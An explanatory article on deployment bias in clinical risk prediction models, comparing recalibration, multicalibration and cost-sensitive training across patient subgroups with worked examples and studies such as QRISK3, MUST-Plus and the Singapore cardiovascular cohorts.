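# Recalibration and cost-sensitive training as remedies for biased clinical prediction models, and where they fail across patient groups

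## What is deployment bias in clinical prediction, and what do the two remedies change?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or machine-learning system that estimates the probability that a patient has or will develop a condition. Doctors use these models to make decisions such as who should take a drug against heart disease and which feverish infants need a urine test. A model can serve one group of patients worse than another. If it underestimates risk in women, for example, some women who should be treated will not be.

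Statisticians offer two main remedies. Recalibration keeps the fitted model but adjusts its predicted probabilities to match the risk observed in each group. Cost-sensitive training changes how the model is fitted, weighting errors in proportion to the clinical harm they do. Bias can arise at several points between the medical record and the patient, and whether either remedy helps depends on where it arises.

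### From the medical record to the patient

NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the National Health Service in England, tells doctors to use a model called QRISK3 when deciding whether to prescribe a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to people aged 25 to 84 who have no cardiovascular disease. QRISK3 uses entries in the patient's record, such as age, migraine, severe mental illness and steroid treatment, to estimate the probability of a heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years. NICE also sets a decision threshold, the predicted risk at or above which doctors treat, test or flag a patient. Here the threshold is 10%, and the treatment is 20 mg of atorvastatin. The doctor and patient discuss the benefits and harms, the patient accepts or declines, and in the following years the patient either has a heart attack or does not. The process therefore runs from data to predicted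 risk, through a threshold to an action, and then to an outcome.

NICE tells doctors not to rule out atorvastatin merely because someone scores below the 10% threshold, if the person has an informed preference for the drug or the score may be too low. It also lists people whose risk the tools may underestimate, including people who are on HIV treatment, have an autoimmune disease or have recently given up smoking.

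A threshold can also be interpreted only alongside the model it goes with. American cardiologists changed both at once in 2026. Their new guideline replaced the older Pooled Cohort Equations with PREVENT, which estimates the risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (ASCVD), meaning heart attacks and strokes caused by diseased arteries. Under the new cut-offs, as Khan and Eaton set them out in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, drug treatment is recommended from a ten-year risk of 5% and reasonable from 3%. These cut-offs loosen the criteria less than they appear to, because PREVENT's estimates run about 40–50% below the old ones, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), and about as many American adults reach 3% on PREVENT as reached 5% on the old equations. Eligibility still rose by nearly 25 million adults, according to the American College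 of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026). The largest increase was among middle-aged people with a low ten-year risk and a raised thirty-year risk.

### Two senses of "deployment bias"

The strict sense of "deployment bias" comes from computer science. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), later retitled *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Suresh and Guttag sort the harms of machine learning by the point at which they arise. They reserve the term for a mismatch between the problem developers built a model to solve and the way people use it. Their example is that judges have used tools that predict future crime to help decide how long a sentence should be.

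In their notation, a learned function f̂ turns the available data x̂ into a prediction, and a function h combines that prediction with outside information z to give the real-world decision d = h(f̂(x̂), z). Deployment bias is bias in h. For example, doctors at a practice might act on high QRISK3 scores in men but explain them away in women, so the women could go without statins even if every score were correct.

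Medical authors use the word "bias" more broadly than Suresh and Guttag do. Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, count unequal accuracy, calibration and error rates between groups as bias, and add that it can enter at deployment when people misapply or misread a model. Nazer, Zatarah and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation*, discuss under "model implementation" an algorithm that used health spending as a proxy for medical need, along with models that lose accuracy as the patient population changes. In this broad sense, deployment bias is any unequal harm between groups that appears once a model is in use. Suresh and Guttag would classify both cases differently. They would call the use of spending as a proxy for need measurement bias, which is present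 before deployment. They would call a mismatch between the current population and the training data a form of representation bias.

Identifying the source of bias matters because fixing the wrong one does nothing. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women. She collects more pictures of women, which reduces the problem. A colleague whose hiring model underrates women then collects more records of women, but sees no change because the human ratings he trained the model on were biased against women.

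QRISK3 is a medical example that is harder to classify. NICE's committee noted that the "severe mental illness" group in the model's development data included many people with depression, while general-practice software uses a different definition. The model may therefore underestimate risk for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This is deployment bias in a loose sense, but under the strict scheme it looks more like aggregation bias, the pooling of groups that differ. Recalibrating the model for people with psychosis could in principle correct the error, but it would not help a patient with schizophrenia whose doctor never calculates the score.

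### Ranking patients and stating their risk

A subgroup is a set of patients who share one attribute, such as sex, or several, as Asian women do. There are two ways to judge whether a model works in a subgroup, and a good result on one can hide a bad result on the other.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the outcome above those without it. The term does not refer to unfair treatment here. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk have the outcome.

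Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe increasingly strict ways of checking this. Mean calibration compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. A finer check fits a straight line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The slope b should be 1. If it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, which means too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. If it is above 1, they are too moderate. The intercept a, which statisticians estimate with the slope held at 1, should be 0, and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk. A calibration curve plots the observed proportion of events against predicted risk, and it can show a bend that the intercept and slope do not capture. For a precise curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients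 with the event and 200 without, which means 4,000 people in a subgroup where 5% have the event.

Calibration within groups applies the same test to each subgroup separately. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) expresses it as E[Y | ŝ, Z = z] = ŝ for every z. This means that among patients in group z who receive the score ŝ, the average outcome Y (1 for an event, 0 for none) equals ŝ.

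A model can rank patients well and still misestimate their risk, even across a whole population. Van Calster and colleagues cite a comparison of two heart-risk models in two million British patients. An earlier QRISK model had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while a version of the American Framingham score had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the 20% threshold then in use, the QRISK model would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the Framingham version would have selected 206.

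The same thing can happen in one subgroup while the other looks fine. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients in each of two groups into three risk levels.

| Predicted risk | Patients in each group | Events in group A | Events in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 (2%) | 24 (4%) |
| 6% | 300 | 18 (6%) | 36 (12%) |
| 30% | 100 | 30 (30%) | 60 (60%) |

The AUROC is 0.78 in group A and 0.80 in group B, so the model ranks patients at least as well in group B. Its predicted probabilities are correct in group A but half the true risk in group B. With a treatment threshold of 10%, doctors treat 100 patients in each group. In group B, they do not treat another 300 patients whose true risk is 12%, because the model predicts 6%, and 36 of them have the event.

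An auditor would not have detected the problem from error rates, and one who looked only at ranking and missed cases would pass this model. The false-negative rate, the share of patients with the outcome whom the model misses, is 50% in both groups: 30 of 60 in group A and 60 of 120 in group B. The false-positive rate, the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags, is about 7% in group A and 5% in group B.

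Real calibration gaps are often smaller. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) describes a model of death within 30 days of intensive care that ranked patients well in every racial group, with AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.91. Predicted and observed risk still differed by 2.4 percentage points among Black patients and by 3 points among those of other or unknown race, and the audit flagged both groups for recalibration. Ranking can also differ between groups when the overall ratio of observed to expected events does not. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026), that ratio was 1.00 for Black, White, female and male patients, but the AUROC ranged from 0.69 in White patients to 0.73 in men. The average gap along the calibration curve was also somewhat wider for Black patients, a difference the ratio does not capture.

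### Where each remedy acts

Recalibration adjusts the predicted risk after training. In the invented example, it doubles every probability in group B. The 300 people at 6% move to 12%, cross the threshold and are offered treatment, while the order of patients within the group stays the same. A clinic could make the same treatment decisions by leaving the scores alone and lowering group B's threshold to 5%. But the patients would then hear a figure half their real risk, and NICE wants doctors to offer people information about their absolute risk before they choose.

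Cost-sensitive training acts earlier, while the model is being fitted. Fitting normally minimises the model's total error on past patients. With cost weights, a missed heart attack might add nine times as much to that total as an unnecessary prescription. The fitted model then tends to give higher scores, which can no longer be read directly as probabilities. Developers can also apply costs only at the threshold, using a measure called net benefit that weighs treated cases against needless treatment.

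Both remedies change the score the doctor sees or which side of the decision threshold it falls on, but they don't change h, the step in which a doctor who knows other things about the patient decides what to do. To improve that step, Suresh and Guttag suggest models that are easier to interpret, or an interface that helps people read the output as its developers intended. They acknowledge that this is hard because h depends on institutions and human judgement, which the developer doesn't control.

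Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* that a model can predict equally well across groups and still lead to unequal decisions, and that even equal decisions can lead to unequal outcomes. Their test case is UTICalc, which estimates the risk of urinary tract infection in feverish children under two and recommends taking urine by catheter when the risk is 2% or more. In 2022 its developers replaced race as a predictor with the child's history of infection and the duration of the fever. Changing the predictors is different from recalibration and cost weighting, but it also alters the score.

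The revision significantly narrowed the difference in sensitivity (the share of true infections the model detects) between Black children and the rest. With the revised model, 27 of 112 Black children gained a catheter recommendation and 7 lost one, while 8 of 180 other children gained one and 35 lost one. Anderson and colleagues then ran both versions through a decision tree that gave each possible outcome for the child a value derived from costs. The gap in expected value between the groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007, where the average value was 0.95, but the change was not statistically significant.

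They conclude that predictions can be fair without outcomes being fair, and vice versa. The results are weak evidence that the revision did nothing for outcomes, because the outcome gap did halve, the counts are small, and the outcomes came from a decision tree rather than from following up the children. But nobody could have calculated the outcome gap from the sensitivity gap.

### How often anyone checks

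All of this assumes that someone has checked the model's results by subgroup, but usually nobody has. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined 45 influential papers on models for heart disease and COVID-19. None used a formal fairness measure, such as a comparison of error rates between groups. Comparing AUROC by sex or race was "somewhat common", but the invented model above would have passed that check. Their search covered only highly cited papers on two diseases, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the field.

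Reviews of other specialties also found that few studies assessed calibration or subgroup performance. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (2026) found that 8 of 121 studies reported performance by subgroup or tried to reduce bias, and 105 did not mention equity. Among studies of AI against antimicrobial resistance, *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* (2026) found that 22.5% reported calibration and 16.2% compared subgroups. In *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data*, Shahzad, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that only four of 48 fertility treatment studies assessed the calibration slope.

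Products already on sale are little better documented. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 validation studies of radiology software. These products read images rather than forecast risk, but the reporting problem is the same. Only 77 studies gave both the number of patients in a subgroup and the results for it, and Walston and colleagues found no evidence that newer studies did so more often.

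Walston and colleagues also calculated how low a subgroup's sensitivity can be when only the overall sensitivity is known. If overall sensitivity is S and the subgroup makes up a share x of the patients, the minimum is 1 − (1 − S)/x, which occurs when every missed patient belongs to the subgroup. For one chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%, in studies where 47% of patients were women, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, as Asian patients typically did, an overall sensitivity below about 85% is compatible with missing every case in the group. Reanalysing old studies may not supply the missing subgroup figures, because 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined may be too small for a subgroup analysis.

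## How does recalibration by subgroup work, and how much error does it remove?

If an audit finds that a model underestimates risk in one group, a statistician can recalibrate the model for that group. This requires each past patient's score and whether the outcome occurred. Recalibration methods differ in how flexible a correction they allow, and the more flexible ones need data from more patients.

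### From one shift to a free curve

Intercept correction, also known as recalibration-in-the-large, adds a single constant a to every score in the group:

log-odds of the corrected risk = a + log-odds of the original risk

The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Correcting risks on the log-odds scale keeps them between 0 and 100%, whereas adding percentage points could push them outside that range.

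Suppose that 16% of the group B patients who score 8% have the outcome. The log-odds are −2.44 for 8% and −1.66 for 16%, so the correction a is about 0.78. Adding it raises these patients' scores to 16%, above a 10% treatment threshold. It also multiplies the odds for everyone else in the group by 2.19. A patient at 5% goes to 10.3%, and anyone who used to score above about 4.8% now qualifies for treatment. This is appropriate if the model underestimated the odds by the same factor throughout the group. If it was wrong only for patients near 8%, doctors would now overtreat some of the others.

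Logistic recalibration, which machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling, adds a slope:

log-odds of the corrected risk = a + b × log-odds of the original risk

Recalibration corrects predictions with the same line that statisticians use to check calibration. They estimate the intercept a and slope b with a logistic regression whose only predictor is the original score on the log-odds scale. A slope below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, and a slope above 1 spreads predictions out. Adjusting a and b can't fix a curved pattern of error, such as when a model is right for low-risk and high-risk patients but too low for those in between.

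Isotonic regression requires only that the corrected risk never fall as the original score rises, without assuming a straight-line relationship. The algorithm sorts patients by score and merges neighbouring blocks whose event rates are out of order. For example, if four equal blocks had rates of 3%, 9%, 7% and 20%, it would merge the middle two at 8%. The resulting step function can follow any rising shape, but each step depends only on the patients in it, so in a small group the steps follow chance variation in event rates.

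The invented group B from the previous section, where the model predicted half the true risk at every level, shows how the three methods differ.

| Original score | Patients | True risk | Intercept only | Intercept and slope | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 4% | 4.7% | 3.7% | 4% |
| 6% | 300 | 12% | 13.5% | 13.0% | 12% |
| 30% | 100 | 60% | 51.1% | 58.9% | 60% |

All three methods get the group's average risk right, at 12%. Adjusting the intercept alone leaves the sickest patients with a predicted risk of 51%, because doubling a high risk takes a bigger shift in log-odds than doubling a low one. Isotonic regression is exact here only because the example has three score levels and no chance variation. The choice of method makes no difference at a 10% threshold, since all three put the same 400 patients above it. A correction used for treatment decisions therefore has to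 be accurate near the threshold, and a straight line fitted to all patients may not be. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) cites work suggesting that logistic recalibration may be adequate when the error near the threshold follows the same pattern as in most of the data.

### Correcting many overlapping subgroups

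Recalibrating by one attribute at a time can miss errors in groups defined by two. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for every patient in four groups of equal size. The true risk is 15% for Asian women and non-Asian men, and 5% for Asian men and non-Asian women. The average true risk is therefore 10% for women, men, Asian patients and non-Asian patients. An audit by sex and then by ethnicity would show no error, although the prediction is off by 5 percentage points for every patient.

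Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration to deal with this. A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated, within a stated error, in every one of a large collection of overlapping subgroups. As a correction to an existing model, the algorithm works like this:

1. Choose the collection of subgroups, for example women, Asian patients, Asian women and patients over 75.
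2. Divide the predictions into bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
3. In every subgroup and bin with enough patients, compare the average prediction with the share who had the outcome.
4. Where the gap exceeds the tolerance, shift the predictions of everyone in that subgroup and bin by the size of the gap.
5. Check all the subgroups again with the new predictions, and stop when no gap exceeds the tolerance.

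The algorithm has to repeat its corrections because the subgroups overlap. In the example, with one wide bin, it adds 5 points for Asian women. That fixes their predictions but puts women as a whole at 12.5% against a true 10%, which creates a new gap to correct. The process must still end, because each correction of a large enough gap in a large enough group reduces the squared error between the predictions and the true risks by at least a fixed amount, and that error can't fall below zero. To use the result on new patients, the developer saves the corrections and applies them in the same order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

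Multicalibration should not reduce accuracy much. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any model has a multicalibrated version whose average squared error is higher by less than six times the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the error could still rise by nearly 0.06, so the guarantee is loose for a model of rare events. More reassuringly, they also show that if the procedure changes the predictions a lot, it improves them.

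The developer has to choose the tolerance and the minimum group size, and can choose either badly. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* used a tolerance of one percentage point and ignored any combination of subgroup and bin with less than 0.1% of the sample. In a sample of 100,000, that minimum allows combinations with as few as 100 patients. If 10 of those 100 have the event, the observed rate of 10% is uncertain by about 6 points either way, and an algorithm set to match it within one point will mostly be fitting noise. Estimating a 10% rate to within one point requires about 3,500 patients.

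Ten equal bins are too wide for some medical decisions, because they group together everyone below 10% risk, while doctors decide about statins at thresholds of 3%, 5% or 10%. The model could be right on average for a subgroup within that bin while underestimating risk for its 8% patients and overestimating it for its 2% patients. A tolerance of one percentage point also allows an error half the size of a 2% risk. Narrower bins help but leave fewer patients in each. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) explain in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that the standard algorithm corrects each bin independently, so a correction learned from a bin with too few cases will not carry over to new patients. They analyse an alternative that uses the previous round's prediction as an extra predictor and sorts patients into bins only once, at the end, but they say it does not necessarily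 need less data.

The method's data needs depend far more on the error tolerance and the size of the groups than on their number. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) reports that, under one common definition, the number of patients needed grows with the inverse cube of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes about eight times as many patients. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups. In the original analysis by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, halving the minimum group size nearly triples the number of patients needed.

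These results don't all measure error the same way, which matters for minorities. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure error relative to the size of the group, so a small group counts as much as a large one. The definition that Globus-Harris and Livni Navon use weights each group's error by its share of the whole population. Under this definition, if a model underestimates risk by 8 percentage points in a group that makes up 1% of patients, the error counts as 0.0008, well inside a tolerance of 0.01. A hospital told that its model is multicalibrated should ask which definition the developer used.

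The procedure may not always be worthwhile, because the developer has to hold back some patients from training to fit the corrections. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) found across a broad range of datasets and models that models already calibrated overall tend to be fairly well multicalibrated too. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon note that on some tasks, ordinary calibration methods such as isotonic regression gave better results across subgroups than splitting the data and multicalibrating. Most of those datasets are not clinical, though, and some medical models with good overall calibration have had large errors in subgroups.

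### What happened in real patient records

In an early clinical test of multicalibration, Barda and colleagues (2021) examined two risk models using patients of Clalit, an Israeli healthcare provider. They tested the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate the risk of heart attack and stroke, in 1,021,041 patients, and FRAX, which estimates the risk of a bone fracture, in 1,116,324. Both models were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many of the subgroups formed by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

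Researchers applied an adapted version of the algorithm and compared predicted with observed risk in each subgroup. The variance of that comparison across subgroups fell by 98.8% for the heart model and 94.3% for the fracture model. Because variance is in squared units, the standard deviation fell by less, about 89% and 76%. These are still large improvements, but they measure differences between subgroups, so the error in patients' predictions did not necessarily fall by the same percentages.

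Barda and colleagues fitted the corrections on 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%, according to a review by Tseng and colleagues. That rules out simple overfitting. Every subgroup had at least 5,000 members, enough for about 250 events at a 5% risk. But the test patients came from the same Clalit population, so the result can't show how well the corrections would work in another health system, in later years or in a group of 500. The study also didn't follow patients to see whether doctors treated them differently.

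Some of the same researchers later tested a related correction, multiaccuracy, on patients unlike those it was fitted on. Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement than multicalibration because the average prediction has to be right only in each subgroup, not in each bin within it. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments simulating changes of place and time and the effects of migration. The correction reduced the subgroups' mean calibration error by 71.8%, and the variance by 70.7%, in the new population.

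Five Mount Sinai hospitals in New York have used MUST-Plus since 2020 to estimate each inpatient's chance of being malnourished, and dietitians use the score to decide whom to see first. Liou and colleagues recalibrated the model on 49,652 patients from 2021 and 2022 and tested the corrections on 17,278 from 2023. The original model ranked patients fairly well, with a concordance index (a measure similar to AUROC) of 0.81, but it greatly overestimated their risk, with an average gap of 19 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. Correcting the intercept cut the average gap to 4 points but reduced the largest gap on the calibration curve only from 26 points to 22. Correcting the slope as well reduced the average gap to 1 point and the largest to 3.

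The average gap also fell within subgroups, from 24 points to 1 in women, from 15 to 2 in men, from 17 to 1 in Black patients and from 20 to 2 in White patients. It is hard to tell how much of this a single correction for everybody could have achieved. Liou and colleagues describe fitting the corrections on all patients together, but that would have moved men and women by the same rule and left most of the difference between them. Before correction, the calibration intercepts for men and women differed by 0.61 on the log-odds scale. After the intercept correction, they were 0.39 and 0.40. That looks more like a separate correction for each sex, unless the 2023 patients happened to differ in a way that removed the difference between the intercepts.

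A hospital that recalibrates a model has to reset its cut-offs at the same time. Without that change, the better probabilities would have made this screening worse. The hospitals flagged patients at cut-offs between 44% and 58%, chosen for the old, inflated scores. The published intercept and slope convert an old score of 50% to about 24%. With the cut-offs unchanged, sensitivity fell from 75% to 35% overall, and to 27% in women. The 2023 sample contained 4,005 malnourished patients, so the model would miss about 2,600 of them instead of about 1,000. Specificity, the share of well-nourished patients it correctly leaves unflagged, rose from 74% to 93%. Lower cut-offs should restore the sensitivity, as Liou and colleagues expect, because the correction keeps patients in the same order.

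### Errors that came back in a second cohort

In Singapore, the problem was with the corrections rather than the threshold, because they did not carry over fully from one group of Singaporeans to another. In *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, Lim, Chong and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the White American version of the Pooled Cohort Equations separately for men and women of Chinese, Malay and Indian ethnicity. They fitted the corrections in one cohort of 6,900 people and tested them in another of 8,385. The table gives the number of heart attacks and strokes over ten years.

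| Group | First cohort: predicted / observed | Second cohort: predicted / observed | Error in the second cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese men | 101 / 99 | 163 / 125 | 30% too high |
| Chinese women | 43 / 42 | 75 / 50 | 49% too high |
| Malay men | 86 / 92 | 239 / 233 | 3% too high |
| Malay women | 45 / 49 | 112 / 151 | 26% too low |
| Indian men | 97 / 104 | 202 / 208 | 3% too low |
| Indian women | 59 / 63 | 115 / 110 | 5% too high |

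Over the whole second cohort, the recalibrated model predicted only 3% too many events, because its overestimates for Chinese patients and its underestimate for Malay women nearly cancelled out. An audit that checked only the total would have missed both errors. The recalibrated model still did better than the original, but if doctors in the second cohort had used it, they would have tended to overtreat Chinese women and undertreat Malay women.

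Lim and colleagues point out that the second cohort was older, with a mean age of 58 against 45, and had more diabetes and high blood pressure. The small number of events probably contributed too. The correction for Chinese women used about 42 events, and chance alone makes a count that small uncertain by roughly 30% either way. But coarser corrections did no better. The SCORE2 Asia–Pacific model uses one set of factors for each region, with no adjustment for ethnicity, and it predicted more than twice the observed risk among Chinese participants with low or middling predicted risk.

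Results from Africa and Europe look more favourable at first. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* (Fortuin‐de Smidt, Wennberg and colleagues, 2026) tested five diabetes models on 1,607 Ghanaians, some of them migrants, 515 Black South Africans from Soweto and 3,044 Swedes. Dysglycaemia means diabetes or the raised blood sugar that often precedes it. Before correction, most of the models severely underestimated the risk. The worst was the only one developed in sub-Saharan Africa, which predicted less than a tenth of the cases in each cohort. Much of the underestimation was to be expected, because the models were built to predict or detect diabetes alone, which is rarer than dysglycaemia.

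Logistic recalibration reduced the average error to at most 2.3 percentage points in the Ghanaian and Swedish cohorts and 3.4 points in Soweto. But Fortuin‐de Smidt and colleagues fitted and checked each correction on the same people. A logistic regression with an intercept always makes the average prediction equal the observed rate in the data used to fit it, so the overall underestimate had to disappear. The error along the rest of the curve is more informative, though it is probably also smaller than it would be in new people. The results support the idea that a model from one continent can be fitted to people on another, provided each population gets its own correction. The study did not test whether a correction holds for new people from the same population, which is where the Singapore model had trouble. Some error by sex also remained, with no consistent pattern across the cohorts.

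One of the Swedish results shows how recalibration can hide the reason for an error. A version of the American Framingham model overestimated risk there by 78%. This version left out HDL cholesterol, which lowers the predicted risk, because more than three-quarters of the participants had no measurement of it. Among the 664 people who did have a measurement, the complete model underestimated risk by 26%. Recalibration would make either version right on average, but in the version without HDL it would be compensating for the missing measurements.

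*Against reflexive recalibration* criticises the habit of adjusting a model without asking why it was wrong. One of its examples is the Framingham heart model, which overestimated risk in Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers replaced the average risk factors and event rate with each group's own, but did not discuss why the model had failed for those groups in particular. The criticism seems fair, because whether recalibration is the right fix depends on the cause of the error. A new intercept corrects the error if the group really has a different baseline risk. But if a clinic has recorded a predictor differently or not at all, the correction will become wrong as soon as the clinic fixes its records.

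### Why recalibration cannot improve ranking

Shifting the intercept, or applying a line with a positive slope, keeps patients within a group in the same order of predicted risk. AUROC depends only on that order, so it can't change within the group. Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two patients. If each group has its own correction, patients in different groups can change places. For example, someone in group B who moves from 8% to 16% overtakes someone in group A at 9%. Such changes can raise or lower the AUROC for all patients combined while leaving it the same within each group.

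The Singapore cohorts show that predicting the right number of events in a group is separate from ranking its patients correctly by risk. In the second cohort, the recalibrated model predicted the number of events among Indian men to within 3%, but its risk ranking was less accurate for them than for any of the other five groups, with a concordance index of 0.69. It predicted 49% too many events for Chinese women, but its ranking was most accurate for them, at 0.82. Recalibration did not change these indices.

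Recalibration can do little for a group whose predictors carry little information. If they carry none, the only calibrated score is the group's average risk, given to everyone. If that average is 12%, doctors treat the whole group at a 10% threshold and nobody at a 15% threshold. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that, in general, a model can be perfectly calibrated for a group by giving every member the group's average, which disadvantages the members who differ most from it.

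The Soweto cohort came close to this. Concordance ranged from 0.59 to 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 35% of participants developed dysglycaemia. The fitted slope for DESIR, a French model, was 0.24. If DESIR originally scored two people at 5% and 20%, the second had nearly five times the odds of the first. Correcting with that slope reduces the ratio to about 1.45. The corrected risks are better calibrated, but they give a nurse little reason to choose one person over the other for a prevention programme.

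Multicalibration can partly overcome this limit. It can change the order of patients by adjusting predictions for a subgroup within a larger group, but only if the developer can identify a subgroup whose observed risk differs from its predicted risk. This requires information that the original score failed to use. If the records lack that information, the model needs better predictors. For example, FINDRISK, the Finnish model in the diabetes study, sorts people into fixed waist-size categories. Fortuin‐de Smidt and colleagues cite evidence that the usual cut-off of 80 cm for women is too low for Black South African women and that 91.8 cm may suit them better. In Soweto 60% of the women had obesity, so many of them would be above the 80 cm cut-off. Using the actual measurement could distinguish some of those women, which no correction to the finished score can do.

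## Which subgroups can be corrected, and should the model know a patient's race?

A developer who corrects a model group by group has to decide which groups to correct. Broad groups can hide errors, a problem computer scientists call fairness gerrymandering. In the earlier invented example, an audit by sex and then by ethnicity found nothing because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out within each group.

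A model that includes both sex and ethnicity as predictors can still be wrong for combinations of the two. In the data used to fit it, a standard logistic regression with one term for sex and one for ethnicity predicts the right total number of events for women, for men and for each ethnic group, but not necessarily for Asian women. Ensuring the right total for every combination requires an extra term for each one, and the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added.

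Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 patients have the outcome. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and three income levels make 120 subgroups, with an average of 42 outcomes each, but small subgroups have far fewer. An ethnic group that makes up 0.3% of the patients has about 15 outcomes in total, spread over 24 combinations of sex, age and income.

### What 20 outcomes can tell a statistician

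If a model predicts 16 events in a subgroup of 400 patients (an average risk of 4%) and 20 occur (5%), the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 7.6%. The model may therefore be overestimating the group's risk or predicting little more than half of it.

The estimated intercept correction is 0.23 on the log-odds scale, plus or minus about 0.45. The right correction could therefore be anything from −0.22, which lowers everyone's predicted risk, to 0.68, which nearly doubles their predicted odds. For a patient whose predicted risk is 8%, the estimated correction gives 9.9%, just under a 10% treatment threshold, and the ends of the interval give 6.5% and 14.7%. Four times as many events, 80 in total, would halve the uncertainty, but the interval for a correction of this size would barely exclude zero.

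Leaving such a group uncorrected also has a drawback, since the best guess is still that the model underestimates its risk. A compromise is to move the group's predictions only part of the way towards its own estimate, which leaves some error but adds less noise than a full correction.

### Two emergency departments in Boston

The most direct comparison of broad and narrow groups is *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, in which Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) predicted which emergency patients would be admitted to the hospital. An early prediction lets staff look for a bed before a doctor formally decides to admit the patient. They used 160,016 visits to an adult emergency department between 2011 and 2019, of which 29.5% ended in admission, and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital in the summer of 2019, of which 16.3% ended in admission.

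The models used information from check-in and triage, the patient's history, and self-reported race, ethnicity and gender. Lett and colleagues tried logistic regression and an ensemble of decision trees, and repeated each experiment on 100 random splits of the data into equal training and test halves. They compared no correction, correction for each attribute separately, and correction for intersections of attributes, such as Asian women.

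Lett and colleagues tested two algorithms. Multicalibration corrects a finished model, here with a tolerance of one percentage point. Fairness-oriented multiobjective optimisation (FOMO) acts during training. It scores candidate models on two goals and looks for those that cannot improve on one without getting worse on the other. The first goal was to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity over all patients. The second was to minimise the highest false-negative rate in any subgroup. They chose this second goal over equal false-negative rates because a developer can equalise rates by making the model worse for the groups for which it works well.

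The table gives the average result across the intersectional subgroups in the test data. Calibration error here is the absolute gap between predicted and observed risk, averaged over risk bins.

| Measure | No correction | Attributes separately | Intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, adults | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, children | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| False-negative rate, adults | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.125 |

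In children, correcting for intersections cut the average false-negative rate from 0.108 to 0.102. This means 6 fewer missed children per 1,000 admissions, compared with 17 fewer missed adults. AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the uncorrected models throughout. But when FOMO reduced missed admissions among children, the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many flagged patients are true cases, fell from 0.67 to 0.64. The drop occurred only at very high thresholds, where the model flags few children.

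The algorithms did better on every measure when they corrected for intersections of attributes rather than single attributes. Intersections accounted for half of the improvement in calibration in adults and a fifth in children. Correcting for race and ethnicity alone helped more than correcting for gender alone.

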